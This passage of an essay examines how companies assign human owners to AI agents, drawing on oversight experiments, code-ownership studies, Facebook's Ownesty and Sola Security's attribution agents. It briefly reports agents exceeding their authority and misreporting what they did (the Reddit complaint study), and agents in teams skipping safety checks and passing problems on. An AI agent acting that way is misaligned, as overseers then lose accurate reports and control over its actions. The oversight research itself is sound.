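A recent experiment with a coding agent casts doubt on the assumption behind all this, that a motivated owner would find the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Before submitting the work, they had to run automatic checks. The instructions warned that these covered only basic functions.

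Each participant got two tasks where the agent's code was correct, two where it had a defect that made the checks fail, and two where it had a defect that the checks didn't catch. In one of the last kind, a program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

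Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), though they did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced where each attempt ended. The last column below is a judgment based on their account, not something they measured.

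| Where the attempt ended | Tasks | Would more effort have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 | Probably |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | Perhaps |
| Checks aimed at a different risk | 5 | Only if they led to other checks |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant didn't recognize | 5 | Perhaps |
| Defect recognized but not fixed | 4 | Probably not |
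| Defect fixed | 28 | |

More motivation would most obviously have helped in the six tasks with no extra check, but those are only 14% of the failures. In 14 others, the participant had already thought about what could go wrong and failed at a later step. Whether more motivation would have helped overall therefore depends mostly on the 23 tasks with general checks. A more motivated participant might have thought of the refund test, or might have rerun the same example five times and become even more confident.

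There is some evidence that effort matters. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. An owner whose agent pays invoices has more at stake than these participants did.

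The evidence that knowledge helps looks somewhat stronger. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were better at recognizing defects, and the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the improvement. The experiment didn't make anyone accountable, so it can't show whether knowledge matters more than accountability, but it suggests that owners need to be able to recognize a failure at least as much as they need a reason to care.

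This is another reason to choose owners from the business side. Pettifer might not be able to read the code, but anyone who runs accounts payable would think of the refund. A programmer would be more likely to notice that the agent crashes when an invoice has no date. An agent's tests are probably best when both the owner and a programmer contribute.

Seeing a failure seems to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an owner who has just dealt with an incident will check the next few results closely and then gradually stop, so a company can't count on an old incident to keep owners careful.

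In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 types of failure, such as agents exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did, and then asked 73 regular users of agents about them. The failures these users rated as most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what anyone caught, but they fit the finding that participants got better after seeing their own results. Sending every owner a short description of each incident in the company might give some of that experience to owners who haven't had an incident themselves.

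Even an owner who knows what to look for can't read everything an agent does. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns reveals some harms only after they have happened. They propose that the responsible person set rules before the agent starts, specify when it must stop and ask, and revise the rules after inspecting the results. Pettifer might specify that the agent may email a supplier only once a day and must stop if a bank account number has changed. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it. It suggests that, at renewal, asking which rule the owner would change after the past quarter is more useful than asking whether the agent has behaved. A sponsor who can't name any rule has probably not been overseeing the agent.

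### When several people share the duty

People are often slower to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another student apparently have a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. An emergency among strangers is very different from a quarterly access review, where people know each other and have weeks to act. But when a group sponsor in Microsoft Entra gets a notice, each member of the group also has others who could act instead.

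A second person doesn't reliably catch what the first one misses either. Skitka also found that pairs were about as likely to make automation errors on the flight task as people working alone. Two people who use the same display and automated aid tend to make the same mistake. A co-sponsor would add more by checking something else. For example, Pettifer could check payments while a colleague in purchasing looks at suppliers' complaints.

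*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) summarizes research in which people felt less responsible for racially biased decisions when AI had contributed to them. The owner of an AI agent might therefore feel that she shares responsibility with the agent, even when hers is the only name in the inventory.

Teams of AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why agents working together on software and consulting tasks can act less safely than one agent alone. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification.

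The owners named here were agents, so the result doesn't prove that naming a human owner works. The title of safety lead probably worked as an instruction that assigned the agent a task. Naming may work on people partly in the same way, since a person who learns that checking the permissions is her job no longer has to wonder whether someone else is doing it. The result doesn't show whether she would do it well or still be doing it a year later.

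### The missing experiment

*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, comes closest to testing accountability with an AI agent. Forty people coordinated with an agent on a resource-management task, and the half who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources. But sharing resources is different from catching an agent's errors, and the participants didn't own the agent or have to watch it for months.

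None of the experiments described here randomly assigned named owners to agents that an organization already used. A large company could run such a trial at modest cost, if it avoided naming owners and giving them new duties at the same time. It could divide its teams at random into four groups:

- Teams in one group carry on as before.
- In another, the inventory lists a named owner for each agent, and the company tells that person.
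- In a third, nobody is named, but each team gets two hours a month for its agents and a guide with tests and examples of past failures.
- In the last, each agent has a named owner, who also gets the time and the guide.

Assigning whole teams to the named-owner or comparison group is better than assigning single agents, because a person who owns one agent may start to check others too. Each owner should also expect to be asked about her checks at a random time. Otherwise, the trial would test only the effect of recording her name in a database. To keep the comparison fair, the company would have to ask the teams without named owners the same questions, addressed to the team as a whole.

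The outcomes should include things that owners can't easily fake:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Faults noticed | Share of harmless planted errors that someone reports within a week |
| Access reduced | Share of unused permissions that someone removes |
| Reachability | Time until an engineer finds somebody who can decide whether to stop the agent |
| Survival of the arrangement | Share of agents that someone still answers for a month after an owner or team member leaves |
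| Costs | Hours spent, agents stopped by mistake, and useful agents that nobody agrees to own |

The trial should run for at least a year, so that some owners leave and the novelty wears off. The people who score the reports shouldn't know which group a team belongs to.

Suppose teams without a named owner report 39% of planted errors, the share of silent defects that people fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*, and naming an owner raises this to 55%. With one planted error per team, the company would need about 150 teams with named owners and 150 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company could use the same 300 teams to test whether the time and the guide help, because half of each group would have them. Testing whether naming an owner works better with the guide would take many more teams, so several companies might have to pool their results.

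Naming an owner would still be worthwhile, and cheap, if it cut the time to reach someone from a day to ten minutes but the planted errors still went unnoticed. The company would then know to spend its supervision budget on the guide and the hours. If teams with a guide and no named owner did as well as those with both, the remaining reasons to name one would be emergencies and departures. Existing experiments make that second result quite plausible, but their conditions differ too much from those in a working company to justify skipping the trial.

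## Software companies: keeping owners current for millions of assets

Until a company runs such a trial, the closest evidence from working organizations comes from software companies. They record who changed each piece of code and which pieces later failed, so researchers can check whether code with a clear owner has fewer faults. The largest companies have millions of files and data tables, and some now use software to work out who should own each one.

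### Who changed what in Windows

Windows consists of thousands of program files, shared libraries and drivers, which engineers call binaries. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) compared the faults in the binaries of Windows Vista and Windows 7 with how engineers had divided the work on them.

They measured ownership from the history of changes since the previous release. An engineer's share of a binary is the number of changes she made to it divided by the total number made by everyone, and each file she modifies in one submission counts as one change. The binary's ownership score is the largest share any engineer has. Anyone with less than 5% is a minor contributor, though thresholds from 2% to 10% gave similar results. The two binaries below are invented.

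| | Binary A | Binary B |
|---|---|---|
| Total changes | 200 | 200 |
| Main engineer | 150 changes | 40 changes |
| Other large contributors | 2 engineers with 25 changes each | 3 engineers with 30 changes each |
| Minor contributors | None | 14 engineers with 5 changes each |
| Ownership score | 75% | 20% |

Binaries like B had more faults before release and more failures after it. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, who later tried to reproduce the result, write in *Code ownership in open-source software* (2014) that the ownership measures had tracked faults before release even better than size and complexity did.

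In *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, Bacchelli shows students the first page of the Windows paper, where the researchers explain why managers should care about ownership. A company can't easily make a large program small, but it can change its policy on who works on what. It could enforce ownership if that made a big difference, or stop routing everything through one person if it made little.

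### Why later studies disagreed

*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found that the strength of the relationship between ownership and quality differed between Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser Firefox. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) examined individual files and folders in four Microsoft products. The correlation between a file's ownership score and its number of bugs ranged from −0.25 to −0.48, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Files in which nobody had made at least half the changes had on average six times as many bugs as other files.

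Bugs can bring extra engineers to a file, which would produce the same pattern with cause and effect reversed. That probably isn't the main explanation, because Greiler's team left bug fixes out when they measured ownership. They did this because fixing code reveals little about who owns it, not to rule out reverse causation. They found that including the fixes made little difference.

Outside Microsoft the results were weaker. Foucault and colleagues examined seven open-source Java projects, and at best fewer than half showed a substantial correlation between ownership and faults. Groups of files with a dominant engineer had fewer faults in Ant (a correlation of −0.52) but more in Equinox (0.60). The Equinox result may be partly because code that nobody had touched since the last release counted as having no owner and also had few faults. Once the researchers accounted for size, the remaining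 relationships were moderate at most. *Governing the Commons* (2024) describes a follow-up by the same team, which confirmed a relationship but found that ownership mattered less than the amount of code or the number of recent changes.

Koana, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, repeated the analysis on nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure messaging for healthcare. Higher ownership scores correlated with fewer bugs (−0.63 on average), but the number of minor contributors correlated only weakly with bugs (0.17), unlike at Microsoft.

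Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured ownership. A file that engineers have changed only ten times can't have a minor contributor under the 5% rule, because a single change is already 10% of the total. Greiler's team raised the threshold to 50% for this reason, while Foucault's kept it at 5%. Open-source projects also divide work differently from companies. Foucault's team found that a few "heroes" often did nearly everything, so there was little variation in ownership to explain the faults. Other researchers can rarely check such explanations, because only three of the 79 papers that Koana and colleagues reviewed had public data and code.

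### A share of the work is different from a name

Even a strong and consistent correlation wouldn't show that naming owners reduces faults. Difficult code may attract many engineers and also break often, in which case having fewer contributors wouldn't make it safer. Concentrated work may also help, because an engineer who made 150 of 200 changes knows the code well. But if a manager names an owner for binary B who made only 40 of its changes, being named doesn't improve her knowledge of the code.

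Shared work can be deliberate, too. In interviews for Greiler and colleagues, engineers on Microsoft Office said their group discouraged strong individual ownership but made sure that an expert approved each change. They weren't worried about files they knew they shared, but they were worried about files that, to their surprise, several people had been changing without anyone clearly in charge. The researchers recommend assigning each of these files an owner who knows about every change but doesn't have to make them all. A company could apply the same distinction to agents. An agent that three teams knowingly maintain together may need only a contact person, but one that three teams have each been adjusting without telling the others needs somebody to take charge of it.

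### When the names are written down

GitHub, where programmers store and review code, has let projects declare owners since 2017. A file called CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for which parts of the code. When someone proposes a change to one of those parts, GitHub automatically asks that part's owners to review it.

Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, studied how popular projects use this file. Of the individual owners they identified, 79% were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. A good reviewer may write little code, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. But the researchers also checked ten of these owners at random, and three had not made, proposed or reviewed any changes from 2022 to 2024.

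In each of 162 projects, the researchers checked one recent change to code with a declared owner. An owner had reviewed, approved or merged about 40% of these changes. Across all proposed changes in the wider sample, including those that affected only code without a declared owner, the figure was 19%.

In the year after projects adopted the file, owners did 26% more review work per proposed change than in the year before, and 36% more approving and merging. But total review per change stayed almost the same, so the owners had mostly taken over work that others used to do.

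This study is closer to a test of naming than the Windows studies are, but GitHub also sends requests to the owners it lists, and those requests alone could explain the increase. Some projects may also have added the file because certain people were already taking over the reviews. The study had no comparison group to rule this out, and it didn't measure whether the code improved. For an agent inventory, the result suggests sending the owner each proposed change to an agent's permissions for approval, because a listed owner who never receives anything is easy to ignore.

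### How Facebook's Ownesty suggested owners

Facebook, now Meta, had far too many items for anyone to keep the list of owners correct by hand. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *Ownership at Large*, describe Ownesty, the system that Facebook built to suggest owners. Their account is six years old, so Meta may work quite differently now. At the time, the process had five steps:

1. Facebook kept a record of its assets and their current owners. An asset could be a file of code, a data table or a configuration, and there were a few hundred types.
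2. For each asset, simple rules produced a shortlist of between three and 100 owner candidates. A candidate could be an employee, a team or an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns responding to problems.
3. Ownesty searched activity logs for signs of who worked with the asset. The log of a database tool, for example, showed who had done what to a table and when.
4. A machine-learning model ranked the candidates. It had learned from earlier cases in which people accepted or rejected a suggested owner.
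5. A person saw the suggestion with an explanation, and accepted or rejected it. Acceptance changed the official record, and either answer could help to train the next model. Whether anyone had to confirm a suggestion depended partly on how confident the model was.

Suppose the listed owner of a table of sales figures is an engineer who moved to the advertising team in March. The logs show that a colleague has repaired the table 12 times since then. Ownesty would probably suggest the colleague as the owner and give the repairs as the reason.

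Facebook had many millions of code files. It also had about 100,000 data pipelines of one type, which are programs that move or process data on a schedule. The owners of these pipelines changed about 10,000 times in four months, or roughly 80 times a day, although some days had several hundred changes. At that rate, a company with 1,000 agents would have to update about six owners a week.

Most companies would probably see a lower rate, because Facebook was running a campaign to correct its records and some of the changes fixed old mistakes. Ahlgren's team also attribute the busiest days to work "based on *Ownesty* or otherwise", so the 10,000 changes don't measure the effect of Ownesty alone. They don't report how often people accepted its suggestions or whether the new owners did better than the old ones.

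### An owner and a suitable owner

An asset has an owner if its owner field contains a valid person or group. Facebook could easily detect an empty field and had standard procedures for filling it. Ownesty dealt with the harder problem of whether the owner was the most suitable one, which Ahlgren's team call "ownership health".

An owner can become unsuitable without leaving the company. The engineer who moved to advertising is still an employee, so a search for former employees would miss her table, just as it would miss the three inactive owners on GitHub. Microsoft Entra's sponsor requirement prevents empty fields in new agent identities but doesn't ensure that the sponsor is suitable. When someone leaves, the transfer to their manager can replace an absent owner with an unsuitable one.

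Suitability also depends on the purpose. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that the best person to review a change may not be the best one to handle an incident. Sometimes there is no good answer, because the most suitable candidate has just left or several people are equally suitable.

They define a suitable owner mainly in technical terms, as the person best placed to understand and maintain the asset. This works for a data table, but the owner of an agent that negotiates with suppliers also needs the authority to decide what the company wants from them. A log of database repairs contains no evidence of that authority.

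### Sola Security's agents look for owners

Security teams often know what is wrong with a server but not whom to tell. In November 2026, researchers at Sola Security, which sells security software, published a system of AI agents that searches an organization's records for the people responsible for its cloud resources. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of 300 security and IT professionals, about half of whom spent at least as much time coordinating fixes, which includes finding owners, as analyzing the risks.

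The system returns a set of people and teams instead of a single owner. The researchers sort each one's relationship to the resource into one of five patterns, and they gave each pattern a weight for scoring their test. The examples apply the patterns to Joan Pettifer's invoice agent.

| Pattern | Usual weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit owner: named on the resource, or shown to have created it | 1.0 | The agent's record contains Pettifer's email address |
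| Direct work: builds, changes, runs or answers for it, or for the thing it exists for | 1.0 | The systems administrator maintains its configuration |
| Indirect work: does the same for something around it | 0.5 | An engineer runs the mail server it uses |
| Relies on it: uses it, or reports problems with it | 0.25 | The treasury team plans the company's cash from its results |
| Peripheral: has only a weak link to it | 0.1 | A colleague once mentioned it in a ticket |

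Software never counts as an owner. If an automated pipeline created a server, the system finds the code change that started the pipeline and treats the people who wrote or reviewed it as possible owners.

Before it looks at any resource, the system studies how the organization keeps its records. It might discover that a label on each server names a code repository. It keeps such a lookup only if ordinary code can confirm, using the organization's own data, that the lookup leads to people. An agent then investigates each resource. It might infer from the name "payments-api-prod-alb" that a resource belongs to the payments system, and search for tickets and code about payments. The researchers don't let the AI model state its own confidence, so fixed rules calculate how confident the system should be in each candidate owner.

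The test covered 100 resources of 50 types on Amazon's cloud. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that ran on the same AI model and could search the organization's live systems. They pooled the people either system proposed, checked the evidence for each, and calculated the share of confirmed people each system had found. This share, called recall, gives more weight to people with a stronger relation to the resource.

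| | Sola's system | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted recall | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| Explicit owners found, out of 49 | 47 | 48 |
| People in direct work found where there was no explicit owner, out of 123 | 117 | 47 |
| People with weaker links found, out of 40 | 20 | 29 |
| Cost per resource | $0.63 | $0.68 |

Both systems nearly always found the owner when a resource had an explicit one. When it didn't, Sola's system found 95% of the people who worked directly on the resource, and the general agent found 38%. Much of this gap came from code history, which provided evidence for 46% of the people Sola's system found and 2% of those the general agent found.

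These results are promising, but they come from a company testing its own design in one organization, with 73 people in its staff directory. Recall also leaves out any owner whom both systems missed. An AI model judged the evidence. It agreed with the researchers on all 23 borderline cases they had labeled by hand, but they didn't compare it more widely with human judges. The general agent got no definition of ownership or advice on where to look, so a page of instructions might have narrowed the gap. Because the organization had no central register of owners, the study can't show whether inferred owners are better than declared ones.

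Most companies could afford this. At $0.63 each, investigating all 59,309 resources of the relevant types in that organization would cost about $37,000, plus the initial study of its records. A company with 2,000 agents, the top of the range for the average suggested by Microsoft's figures, would pay about $1,260. This assumes that agents cost the same to investigate as servers, which nobody has tested.

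Sola's system found somebody for 99 of the 100 resources. This helps an engineer who needs someone to call, but it could also make an orphaned agent appear to have an owner. When nobody works directly on a resource, the researchers' scoring gives full weight to people who work on it indirectly. The system could then earn full marks for finding the engineer who runs the mail server, even if she has never heard of the agent. Gilat and colleagues mention a product from another company, Zafran, that names no one when the evidence is insufficient. That seems safer for agents.

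### An agent with no sponsor

Suppose Pettifer's company finds an agent called freight-check, which runs under an ordinary service principal and therefore never needed a sponsor. Every week it checks freight companies' bills against their quotes and emails the companies about overcharges. Someone has asked for it to have access to contracts, and nobody knows who should decide. A search of the company's records turns up these candidates.

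| Record | What it shows | Candidate | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment record | A pipeline created the agent's account | Nobody directly, but it leads to the code history | None, because the pipeline is software |
| Code history | Neil Farrow made 31 of 36 changes, the last in May | Farrow, a developer who now works on the company's website | Direct work |
| January ticket | The logistics manager asked for the agent | Nobody, because she left in June | None, because she is a former employee |
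| August ticket | Ines Duarte reported an email to the wrong freight company | Duarte, a freight clerk | Relies on it |
| Cloud settings | An administrator runs the account that hosts the agent | The administrator | Indirect work |

Farrow is the best candidate on this evidence. He could explain in ten minutes how the agent works and what might go wrong if it could read contracts. But he might well refuse to own it. His new manager hasn't given him time for it, and he has no authority to decide whether recovering $40 is worth an argument with a freight company. If he accepted, he would also take the blame for its next mistake.

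According to Ahlgren's team, people at Facebook could reject, delegate or escalate a suggestion. Farrow might suggest Duarte, who uses the agent every week but has no say over its access. Or Farrow might take the matter to the new logistics manager, who started in July. The manager isn't in the table because she has never touched the agent or written a ticket about it, and she didn't know it existed until now. But she is the right owner because she decides how the company deals with freight companies.

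Ideally, she accepts the role and Farrow, with his manager's agreement, answers technical questions until the end of January. If she also refuses, the company will know that nobody in charge of freight wants the agent, and it could disable freight-check and see who complains.

### Can a log make someone accountable?

Inferring owners makes sense because people rarely update an owner field but constantly leave traces of their work. When Farrow moved to the website team, the code history showed that he had stopped looking after the agent, though no form recorded it. Candidates identified this way are also likely to know the system, unlike a manager who inherits it from someone who has left.

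The main objection to inferring owners from a log is that they haven't agreed to answer for anything. Farrow may not even know he is on the list. He made those 31 code changes because somebody asked him to, and it would be unfair to treat them as a promise to watch the agent for years. An owner also needs time and authority, and being identified from a log gives him neither.

Inferring owners from recent work could also discourage people from helping. Ahlgren's team give an example in which the system might show an engineer that it would have suggested her as the owner if she had worked on the file in the past two days. This would give engineers a reason to leave broken files alone. The most productive people would also get the most suggestions. A developer who built 40 agents would be the best candidate to own all of them, though he couldn't look after that many.

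Supporters of inference can fairly answer that many declared owners haven't agreed either. Entra makes the creator of an agent its sponsor by default, and an employee may find out only when something breaks. Not every duty at work depends on consent, since managers also assign jobs that nobody volunteered for. But a manager who assigns a job normally tells the employee, hears any objection and can take other work away, and none of this happens when software only ranks candidates.

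Inference therefore seems best used to find people and check declared owners, with a manager making the appointment. In an emergency, the engineer on duty needs only information, so she can call Farrow whether or not he has agreed to own anything. At other times, a company could compare each agent's declared owner with recent records. If the owner has changed departments and someone else has made every change to the agent for six months, the company should ask both whether the entry is still right.

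It shouldn't replace the owner automatically, because a good business owner may leave few traces. Pettifer might read the invoice agent's results every week without changing anything, and a system that counted only changes would classify her as absent. The records also may not go back far enough. In Sola's test, the cloud audit log covered only the last 90 days, which is too short to show who last handled an agent that runs once a year.

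An inventory could have one field for the owner and the date they accepted the role, and another for an automatically updated list of people who know the agent. For freight-check, the first field would be empty and the second would list Farrow first. If the company copied his name into the first field to complete the entry, the inventory would no longer show the most important fact about the agent, that nobody has agreed to be responsible for it.
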